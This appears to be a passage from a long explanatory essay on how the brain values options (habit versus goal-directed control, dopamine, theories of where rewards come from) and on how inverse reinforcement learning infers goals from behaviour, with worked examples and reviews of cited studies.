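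The study of bundles suggests two changes to the experiment. Two rewards together may be worth less than their sum, so the experimenter should match the pair with a single reward that the monkey finds equally good, whatever its volume. The scale may also shift when two pictures appear instead of one. The experimenter would therefore need to estimate the constant σ from other trials and predict the response in advance, because a formula adjusted afterwards could fit almost any result.

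Even a successful test of this kind would only show that the brain can add juice to juice. A test of a common scale should use options with nothing obvious in common, such as a drink and relief from an unpleasant puff of air, so that the monkey can't compare them attribute by attribute. Suppose the monkey learned about each option separately, by choosing between that option and various amounts of water. If one drink and one kind of relief were each worth four drops of water on a common scale, the monkey should be indifferent between them the first time it saw them together, and the same neurons should respond equally to both. Slightly stimulating the neurons for the drink should then make the monkey give up more water or more relief for it, by matching amounts. We would have no reason to expect these results if the monkey had only learned a separate policy for each familiar pair.

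## Which of the brain's valuation systems holds a person's values?

Even if the brain does put everything on one scale, it may have several ways of working out where a thing belongs on it, and they may disagree. Neuroscientists commonly distinguish three. Suppose the smoker who wants to quit walks past a tobacconist. The smell of smoke draws her towards the door before she has thought about it, which is reflexive (or Pavlovian) control. She reaches for her lighter because she has done so at this corner many times, which is habitual control. Then she thinks about what another ten years of smoking would do to her lungs and walks on, which is goal-directed control.

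Several researchers have tried to identify which of these processes, if any, holds her values. Their proposals depend on how well scientists can separate the processes.

Reflexive control is the easiest to demonstrate. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a cup of food moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached it. If the chick backed away, the food came to it. The chicks kept chasing the food.

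### Pressing for food it no longer wants

Habits are harder to tell from plans, because a rat that presses a lever for food looks the same either way. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then devalue the pellets away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing.

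If a rat presses a lever because it wants the pellets, it should press less once the pellets lose their appeal. Rats do this after moderate training, but after much longer training they keep pressing, apparently because they have learned a direct link between the lever and the act of pressing. That link doesn't include what pressing produces, so it stays the same when the pellets become less appealing.

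In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same pattern in 31 people who pressed keys to earn snacks. After eating one snack until they were tired of it, people with one day's training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days' training did not. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training, and failed each time. In one experiment, students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on that wrist. Two other attempts repeated Tricomi's task. Two later replications by other groups also found no effect of training, but most people in them had barely changed their pressing. Those researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a single day.

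*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of these people still wanted the food because they could save it for later. To test this, the researchers replaced snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing. The share was 77% among those with three days' training and 56% among those with one, whereas the habit theory predicts less adjustment after more training. Students for whom the devaluation had been less effective tended to adjust less, and the researchers found a similar relationship in the data from the two replications.

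That relationship was modest, with a correlation of 0.32 in the new experiment. The threat of losing money may also have made people concentrate hard enough to override real habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that another common test, in which responding starts to *prevent* a reward, has not detected the expected habits in people either. Better evidence for human habits comes from experiments that hurry people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite studies in which participants gave an old, overtrained response when they had to answer very quickly, but the correct one when they had longer. So people probably do form habits, but can usually override simple ones if they have a moment to think.

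### A choice in two steps

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a different test, the two-step task, which relies on the distinction in reinforcement learning between model-free and model-based learners. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out, without representing why, and many researchers treat habits as this kind of learning. A model-based learner works out what each action is likely to lead to, which corresponds to goal-directed control.

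*Active inference and the two-step task* describes a version of the task in which a person's first choice leads to one of two further choices, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose choosing left usually leads to a green screen and choosing right to a yellow one. On either screen, the person chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning drift over time, so the person has to keep learning them.

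Suppose someone chooses left, reaches the yellow screen by the unlikely route, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left was followed by a win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right, which is the better route to yellow. If this person now expects to win 80% of the time on yellow and 40% on green, then

- left is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, and
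- right is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

People's choices often look like a mixture of model-free and model-based strategies, but the mixture is hard to interpret. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that model-free strategies can sometimes look model-based. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) found that small changes to the task can have the same effect. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) reported that people given fuller instructions made almost entirely model-based choices, so some apparently model-free behaviour may come from misunderstanding the task.

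People also have little reason to plan in the original version of the two-step task, because planning hardly increases their winnings, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of model-based planning on the task, even in healthy people. But when the same participants played four-in-a-row, those with vmPFC damage planned less well. A person's score on the two-step task may therefore reflect how they approached that task more than how they generally make decisions.

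### Dopamine and surprise

A model-free learner needs a signal to tell it when to raise or lower a stored value. In reinforcement learning this is the reward prediction error, δ, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward received, V is the value of a state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The learner then updates the value of the state it was in:

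new V(now) = old V(now) + αδ,

where α controls how fast it learns. Suppose a light has come to predict juice worth 4 to a monkey, but this time the monkey gets juice worth 6 and nothing follows. The error is 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. If α is 0.1, the light's value rises from 4 to 4.2. If a tone then starts to come before the light, the appearance of the light will itself be a pleasant surprise, and some of its value will pass back to the tone.

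In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that many dopamine neurons behave like δ. They fire when a monkey gets unexpected juice. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and they briefly fire less than usual if the juice doesn't arrive.

Later work suggests this is only part of what dopamine does. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule that works backwards, from a reward to whatever might have caused it. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum tracked how unexpected an action was rather than how rewarding it was. Such a signal could strengthen an action just because the animal repeats it. Habits formed this way would not reflect any judgement of what the action is worth, even an outdated one.

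### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge separated wanting from liking to explain a puzzle about dopamine. Rats stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine would starve with food in front of them, yet they still reacted with apparent pleasure when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting food but not for enjoying it.

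Wanting can also change before an animal has had a chance to learn. Sotala describes an experiment with rats that disliked a very salty taste. Once they were short of salt, they wanted it even before tasting it again. They could not have been relying on a stored record of how enjoyable the salt had been, because it had always been unpleasant. Berridge's theory, incentive salience, explains this by letting the body's current needs adjust the value an animal has learned, as Juechems and Summerfield explain in *Where does value come from?*

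Wanting and liking may be less separate in people. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine levels, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and a placebo, on different days. The first drug increased the pleasure they reported from music and the second reduced it. This counts against the idea that dopamine plays no part in pleasure, although much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating the next notes, which may involve wanting as well as liking.

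### Would we disown two of the three?

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people violate the axioms of utility theory because the brain's reflexive, habitual and goal-directed systems value options differently and all influence the choice. He thought we might, on reflection, reject what the reflexive and habitual systems contribute. The goal-directed system might then contain something like a utility function, which an AI could use as a guide to what we want. He presented this tentatively, since nobody knew how the systems combined or whether the goal-directed one was coherent. Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that love and friendship might depend on the reflexive and habitual systems.

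If Muehlhauser's explanation is right, people should obey the axioms when reflexes and habits have little influence. The Allais and framing experiments come close to testing this. Participants read about unfamiliar choices, with no food in front of them and no practised response, and many still violated the axioms or reversed their choices. Conflict between the three systems is a poor explanation of Allais choices, though it may explain why a smoker buys cigarettes she has decided to give up. The goal-directed system may itself take shortcuts, such as giving small probabilities too much weight, in which case it does not contain a consistent utility function either.

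The goal-directed system also needs a source of goals. Planning can supply the Impact terms in de Font-Reaulx's formula, but it cannot supply r, an outcome's worth for its own sake. A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets after they have made it sick is using its knowledge that the lever delivers pellets, but that knowledge did not make the pellets disgusting. If we discarded every reflexive response to food, pain and company, the goal-directed system might have very few goals left.

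### Feelings, drives and words

Sotala suggests that values are concepts that group together situations that have rewarded us before, and does not try to choose among the three systems. We feel positively or negatively about these concepts, and those feelings carry at least part of the brain's value function. A person attacked in one street may come to dread walking there, and someone afraid of snakes may start avoiding zoos and then invitations that might lead to a zoo. In both cases, the bad feeling spreads to whatever tends to come before the bad event, much as value passed from the light to the tone.

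The theory gives feelings a plausible role, but Sotala acknowledges that it is too vague to make new predictions. It also fails to predict the existing finding that less emotional people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in moral dilemmas. Sotala focuses on liking, on the grounds that wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but describes this as a conjecture.

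Sotala also distinguishes values that would survive after the original reward is gone from those that would not. A girl might learn to tell the truth because her parents praise her for it, and still tell the truth long after they have died. On Sotala's account, she may have come to value honesty for its own sake. But she also resembles a rat that keeps pressing for unwanted pellets, and psychologists would call the rat's behaviour a habit. To tell which it is, we would need to know whether she still cares about honesty when she thinks about it, or would be glad to be rid of it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raise a similar problem about people who kept pressing for snacks.

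In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) trace human values to three sources: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian values, they use seven systems that Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven described: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI trying to infer someone's values could start with these as a rough guess, and might then need fewer examples to learn the rest. Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between people are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian for the noodles, both might be happy with Thai. But having the same drives doesn't always prevent conflict, as when two animals want the same mate.

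There is good evidence that some of these drives do not depend on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Young rats still play after researchers remove most of it. But we can learn little from this about how a concern for fairness might develop from such drives. Sarma and Hay propose using AI to infer goals from videos of people and of other mammals, and comparing them. This method would be hard to apply to someone filling in a tax return. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron call for researchers to replicate the most important findings in this area first. They also note that scientists disagree about whether emotions are mostly innate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, argues that people largely construct them through social learning.

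Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and AI, puts much more weight on culture. In a 2023 proposal that he called speculative, he argued that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, such as "loyal" or "fair". People learn from those around them which of these words go together and which earn approval, and the concepts become rewarding or unpleasant in their own right. Innate drives influence these values only loosely. On this view, an AI trained on human writing should learn many of the same concepts, although it might not act on them.

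If Millidge is right, repeated association should change what people value, even if nothing rewarding happens. A 2010 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that people do come to like things more after seeing them paired with things they already like, with a moderate average effect. However, these experiments mostly concern mild likes and dislikes, and Sotala would make the same prediction. The similar ranking of values in most societies, described earlier, doesn't settle how much is innate either. People everywhere share the same drives, but they also face many of the same problems in living together, and either could explain the similarity.

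### Where rewards come from

Sotala's account starts from situations that were rewarding but doesn't explain why they were rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but the world only provides tastes, sounds and other sensations, and the brain has to work out which of them are good.

According to one theory, the brain represents desired states, or setpoints, and treats progress towards them as rewarding. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. By the ordinary distance formula, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from its setpoints. One unit of water would reduce the distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food would reduce it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. If the animal had already eaten enough, another unit of food would take it past its setpoint and the reward would be negative. The theory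 therefore explains why eating a lot of something makes it less rewarding, which researchers take for granted in the devaluation experiments.

Juechems and Summerfield think that people also acquire setpoints for things like money, status and moral worth. In one of their experiments, participants collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But the payment rule gave participants a reason to keep the numbers balanced, so the experiment cannot show that people balance money and friendship in the same way. Setpoints also don't easily explain pleasures that meet no need, such as dessert on a full stomach. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things purely because they like them.

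Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a different answer, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem produces the rewards that train the learning subsystem. This raises the question of how people can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, since evolution can't have built in the concept of a scientist.

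Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. A baby laughs when someone tickles it, because innate circuits detect a hint of danger in a safe setting. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of activity in the learning subsystem predict laughter. Years later, a joke can produce some of the same patterns, and the assessor passes its prediction to the steering subsystem, which responds much as it did to the tickling. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One would estimate how good a thought is overall, and others would predict specific reactions such as crying or goosebumps.

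Marblestone offers several pieces of evidence. The steering regions contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types, as we would expect if evolution had put many specialised instructions there. But these regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature, which might need specialised cells anyway. Songbirds provide better evidence that brains can generate their own rewards. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches its memory of an adult's song, although nobody rewards it. This also fits Juechems and Summerfield's theory, with the remembered song as a setpoint. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, so even a small brain may use many different teaching signals. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from confirmed.

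Millidge drew on Byrnes's work, and both think innate rewards and learned concepts matter. They differ mainly on how tightly the two are connected, which researchers could test. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company. If similar circuits keep people valuing friendship, then people whose circuits stopped working should gradually care less about their friends, even if they still understood what friendship was and lived among people who praised it. If Millidge is right that the connection is loose, their friendships should matter to them almost as much as before.

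### Disowning a system

Neuroscientists can't yet test one person reliably enough to show that our smoker reaches for cigarettes out of habit and that her plan to quit comes from goal-directed thinking. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps responding after devaluation may have strong habits or weak goal-directed control, and the usual tests can't distinguish the two. Even a perfect test would show only which system produced the smoking and which produced the plan. To conclude that the plan expresses her values and the habit doesn't, we would also have to assume that goal-directed thinking has more authority than habit.

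That assumption looks right for smoking, but it can be badly wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. His considered judgement reflects what his society taught him, and most readers think his sympathy was a better guide than his judgement.

Researchers could ask people whether they would disown a habit or an impulse after thinking about it, so this is partly an empirical question. The smoker would probably disown her craving, and Huck might have disowned his sympathy. But people do much of this reflection with the same goal-directed thinking whose authority is in question, so we might expect their answers to be biased towards the conclusions of that thinking. Deciding that a helper should follow those conclusions would still be a value judgement, however much we learned about the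 brain.

There may also be no single system that holds a person's values. Hartner (2014) argues in *From desire to subjective value* that the neuroscience of decisions is unlikely to correspond neatly to everyday ideas such as belief and desire. The same could be true of values. The smoker's wish to quit may depend on planning to foresee an illness and on fear to make it matter to her. She may also have learned from other people to think of herself as addicted.

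## How does an algorithm infer goals from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would make a person's behaviour sensible, whether the behaviour came from a plan, a habit or both. This avoids the question of which brain system holds the person's values. The method needs a precise description of the person's situation and an assumption about how people turn goals into actions.

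The usual description is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states s, such as the junctions in a town
- the actions a available in each state, such as the turns a driver can make
- the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ for later rewards, as in the last section

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If a driver's tiredness affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

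Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. But it is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on training robots. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher supplies everything except the reward function, and the algorithm infers it from behaviour.

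Ng and Russell's original algorithms assumed that the person behaved perfectly. But a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour perfect, so it fits any record of behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour was clearly better than the alternatives. However, real people sometimes choose a worse option, and then no sensible reward function meets this requirement.

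### Allowing for noise

Most later methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing action a in state s is

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum covers every action b available in s. Q(s, a) is the long-run worth of an action, including what it leads to, and τ is the amount of noise. When τ is close to zero, the person almost always picks the best action. When it is very large, they choose almost at random.

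Suppose a commuter takes route A on 73% of days and route B on 27%. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

Q(A) − Q(B) = τ × ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ τ.

So she values route A about one noise unit more than route B. If she took A on 95% of days, the gap would be about three units.

Most journeys involve several choices, so the worth of a turn depends on the choices that follow it. Two equations, which together make up the soft Bellman equation, take care of this:

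Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ × ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The first equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state the action leads to. The second gives the value of a state to someone who chooses noisily among the actions available there. It is called "soft" because an ordinary Bellman equation would use the value of the best action.

For example, suppose a left turn leads straight to work, while a right turn leads to a junction with two more roads to work. All three routes have a reward of −2, τ is 1 and there is no discounting. The value of the junction is ln(e⁻² + e⁻²), or about −1.31, so turning right looks better than turning left, which has a value of −2. The driver turns right two thirds of the time and uses each of the three routes equally often, as we would expect of equally good routes. An earlier method, Bayesian IRL, used the ordinary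 Bellman equation, so it would infer from the same data that the roads on the right were about 0.7 units better than the one on the left.

The best-known algorithm, maximum entropy IRL, describes each option by its features, such as minutes of driving or miles beside a river, and gives each feature a weight. It then repeats four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation to find how likely each choice would be.
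3. Work out how much of each feature a person choosing in this way would experience.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that appears more in the real data than in the prediction, and lower the weight of any that appears less.

Suppose our commuter's two routes differ only in that A runs beside a river, and she takes A on 73% of days. With a starting weight of 0 on the river, the algorithm predicts 50%, which is 23 percentage points too low. If each step changes the weight by 4 times the gap, the first step raises the weight to 0.92 (4 × 0.23) and the prediction to 71.5%. The second raises them to 0.98 and 72.7%, and they soon settle at about 1 and 73%.

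The method gets its name from another way to derive it, in which the algorithm picks the most random of the many policies that would produce the right amount of riverside driving. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method in 2008 and tried it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

### The economists' version

Economists had reached almost the same mathematics two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. In Rust's model, the state was the mileage since the last replacement, and each month Zurcher could keep the engine or replace it. Maintenance costs grew with mileage, and replacing the engine was expensive but reset the mileage to zero. Rust looked for the costs that best explained about ten years of records. He could then estimate how many engines the company would buy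 at prices it had never faced.

Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions, it gives the same choice probabilities and soft Bellman equation as maximum entropy IRL. The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Economists assume that Zurcher's choices only looked random because he knew things that Rust did not, perhaps that a particular engine sounded rough, and that he made the best choice given what he knew. In maximum entropy IRL, the person acts as if they valued randomness itself, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as error.

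These readings can lead to opposite advice for someone who wants to help our commuter. Suppose route A is worth 1 to her, route B is worth 0 and the noise unit is 1. Her record of taking A 73% of the time and B 27% fits both readings equally well. If she takes B by mistake, she averages 0.73 a day, and closing B would raise this to 1. If she takes B for a good reason, such as roadworks on A, having both routes is worth ln(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31, a day, and closing B would lower this by 0.31, to 1.

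Computer scientists mostly infer goals to build a machine that behaves well, while economists do it to predict what people would do under a new policy. For example, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences about cars to simulate taxes that Denmark had never tried. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off and reduce pollution.

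### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers at Google inferred route preferences from 110 million trips. The states were about 200 million road segments, and the actions were the turns between them. The reward for each segment depended on features such as its expected travel time, surface and speed limit. The model also had a separate adjustment for every segment, which brought it to 360 million parameters.

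Google wanted a reward function because it is easier to reuse than a policy. The company can calculate and store the reward of each road segment once, then use these rewards to find the best route between any two places. A policy would need different instructions for every destination.

Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* compares its model with a system that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. For driving worldwide, the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the one the driver took rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. The paper reports a global improvement of 16–24% in this match rate, but the upper figure comes from mopeds and scooters in nine test cities. The comparison counts a route as better if more people took it, but all the trips came from people using navigation, so some drivers were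 probably following the app's advice rather than their own preferences.

Much of the gain came from the separate adjustments. In the nine cities, adding them raised exact matches for driving from 46.3% to 50.3%. With the same adjustments, the best of the older IRL methods came within a quarter of a percentage point of that result. Some of the adjustments had nothing to do with what drivers value. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the mistake. Anyone who read the reward function as a list of what drivers care about would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham strongly prefer to go through a gate.

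### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the commuter were as rational as the model assumes and we could watch her forever, we could not fully recover her reward function. For example, we could not recover its scale, because a commuter who cares a lot about the river but chooses erratically looks the same as one who cares a little and chooses carefully. We can infer the ratios between rewards more reliably. If the river adds one noise unit of reward for each commuter and an extra minute of driving subtracts 0.1, then the river is worth ten minutes of driving to both. But noise units can't be compared between people, for the same reason that utilities can't.

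Nor could we recover a constant added to every reward. If a task never ends, adding 5 to the reward for every action changes nothing. (If the task ends on arrival at work, the extra reward for each step would encourage dawdling.)

The third gap is harder to spot. Suppose we give each state s an arbitrary number h(s), called a potential, and replace the reward function with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

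Potential-based shaping adds reward when the person enters a state and subtracts it when they leave, so the additions cancel out over time. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

Imagine a woman who is either at home or in the park, and each hour decides whether to stay or go to the other place. She usually heads for the park and remains there. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 for home and 10 for the park. These two reward functions then produce exactly the same behaviour:

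| What she does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Sets out for the park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stays in the park | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Leaves the park | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

Under the original reward function, she enjoys every hour in the park. Under the shaped one, she gets nothing from being there, but loves setting out and hates leaving. If she plans perfectly, both functions make setting out worth 0.9 more than staying at home, and staying in the park worth 0.9 more than leaving it. If her choices are noisy, the gaps are no longer 0.9, but each gap is still the same under both functions.

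The difference between the two rewards matters when the world changes. Suppose a flood blocks the road, so that whenever she sets out she ends up back at home. She then has no reason to go under the original reward, but under the shaped reward she should keep setting out every hour indefinitely.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that we can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For our commuter, that gives −0.31 for route A and −1.31 for route B, which are one unit apart as before. For behaviour with many steps, such a reward would mean that people never care about the future and simply like doing whatever they usually do. So a perfect fit to someone's behaviour is not evidence that we have found their goals.

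For some purposes this doesn't matter. The same paper proves that, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same, all these reward functions give the same difference in value between any two policies. Starting from home, a life in the park is worth 9 more than a life at home under both columns of the table. Google can therefore compare routes without knowing why people like them, as long as the roads don't change. But finding out what the woman values requires knowing which column is right.

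### Removing the ambiguity

The reward function has four numbers, but her behaviour gives us only two: how often she sets out from home and how often she leaves the park. One solution is to assume values for the other two. Economists often set the reward for one action, typically doing nothing, to zero in every state. Rust's bus-engine model used this kind of assumption. For the woman, staying put would then be worth zero in both places, which selects the shaped reward. If she enjoys the park, that reward is wrong even though it fits her behaviour perfectly.

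The assumption can be reasonable when doing nothing has no further consequences. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang, who ran the study, assumed that someone who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current chapter from their hope for what comes next.

Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on where someone is, not on what they do there. This would select the original reward for the woman, give or take a constant. Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, uses this assumption. The method trains one network to imitate the behaviour and another to tell the imitation from the real thing, then extracts a reward function from the second. In one test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The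 robot could use the learned reward function to work out a new way to crawl, while a policy from an older imitation method failed completely. The assumption guarantees the original reward only if actions have predictable results, and it is often false for people, who mind paying, waiting and walking uphill.

So two reasonable assumptions give different explanations of the same woman's behaviour. Observing more behaviour can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that we can recover a noisily rational agent's reward function up to a constant if we observe it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. The flood would change the woman's environment enough. If she then set out no more often than chance, we could reject the shaped reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition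 in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, though, that the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. A shared reward function may be a reasonable assumption for two robots with the same programming, but two people in different cities probably differ in their tastes as well as their environments. Comparing their behaviour would then mix up the effects of the two.

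All of this assumes that we know what the person believes. If nobody had told the woman about the flood, she would keep setting out under either reward function. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs about probabilities are correct, and IRL methods often do so implicitly. When we already know what people want, we can infer their beliefs instead. Tennis players want to win, so Axel Anderson and colleagues could infer what professional servers believed about their own serves. They concluded that these beliefs were distorted.

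Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that if we don't know an agent's beliefs, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation, even if it chooses perfectly and we know its goal. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and we then ask it to treat patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs about how the treatments work would explain everything the AI has done so far, but one favours the first treatment for the new patients and the other favours the second.

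Models can predict behaviour despite these limits. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to families in the control group of a school subsidy experiment in Mexico. It accurately predicted how the subsidies changed the behaviour of the families who received them. This is a much stronger test than fitting past choices, because the model was fitted only to families without the subsidies. But a success like this supports only one set of assumptions about one kind of decision.

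### How people read each other's goals

People face the same ambiguity every day and usually cope. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that we didn't notice. Baker and colleagues proposed that people decide between such explanations by imagining how a roughly rational person would act with each goal, and then working backwards with Bayes' rule:

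P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose two goals seem equally likely at first. If someone pursuing the first would take a certain step 60% of the time, and someone pursuing the second would take it 20% of the time, then seeing the step raises the probability of the first goal to 75%.

In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien and asked them to rate how likely it was to be heading for each goal. They then compared the ratings with several models, all of which used the noisy-rationality formula. The best model assumed that the alien usually keeps the same goal but sometimes switches. It matched the ratings better than a simple rule based only on the latest step, so people seem to have taken the whole path into account. Their ratings for two of the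 goals stayed about equal while the path was the shortest way to both, and separated as soon as the alien took a step that made sense for only one.

People start to interpret behaviour this way early in life. Studies reviewed by Baker and colleagues found that infants aged 6 to 12 months expect even a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, and to take a new one when the obstacles change. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), five-year-olds explain people's actions by assuming that those people planned to gain as much and give up as little as possible, but it is less clear how much of this infants understand.

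The maze experiment supports the idea that people use something like IRL, but it was an easy case. The participants knew that the alien had a goal, and could see all three candidates. In ordinary life there are countless possible goals, and we manage largely because we already know which ones are likely. The term P(goal) in the formula represents that knowledge, and an algorithm needs a source for it. The experiment also measured agreement between people and a model, not how often people are right about each other. If both people and algorithms overestimate how rational people are, they will make the same mistakes.

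### Learners and people with limited foresight

So far we have assumed that people know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) is about people who are still finding out, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they prefer thrillers. An algorithm that treated every early choice as an expression of taste would infer the wrong preferences.

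What an observer can learn about a viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the viewer's favourite by guessing whatever they chose last. But the researchers prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to find how much better the favourite is than the other options. Two viewers might both end up watching only thrillers, although one quite likes comedies and the other can't stand them.

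Now suppose the viewer settles into noisy rationality and chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror 10%. If we know how noisy the choices are, we can infer from these frequencies that thrillers are about 0.7 noise units better than comedies, which are about 1.1 units better than horror. We can measure the strength of these preferences only because the viewer keeps sometimes choosing the less-preferred genres. The viewer's early experiments matter less as the record grows. These are mathematical results about two idealised kinds of learner, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not test whether real viewers resemble either.

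Standard IRL also assumes that people take the whole future into account. The Google Maps researchers got their best results by assuming that drivers weigh many possible paths for the next ten steps and then rely on a single best route for the rest of the journey. This was only slightly more accurate than assuming unlimited foresight, but training was 70% faster.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting foresight change from moment to moment. The study used data from two simulated tasks, in which 52 people crossed a busy road and 47 overtook cars on a motorway. Its method learns one reward function and several policies, each with a different planning horizon. It then estimates which mixture of policies people use in each situation.

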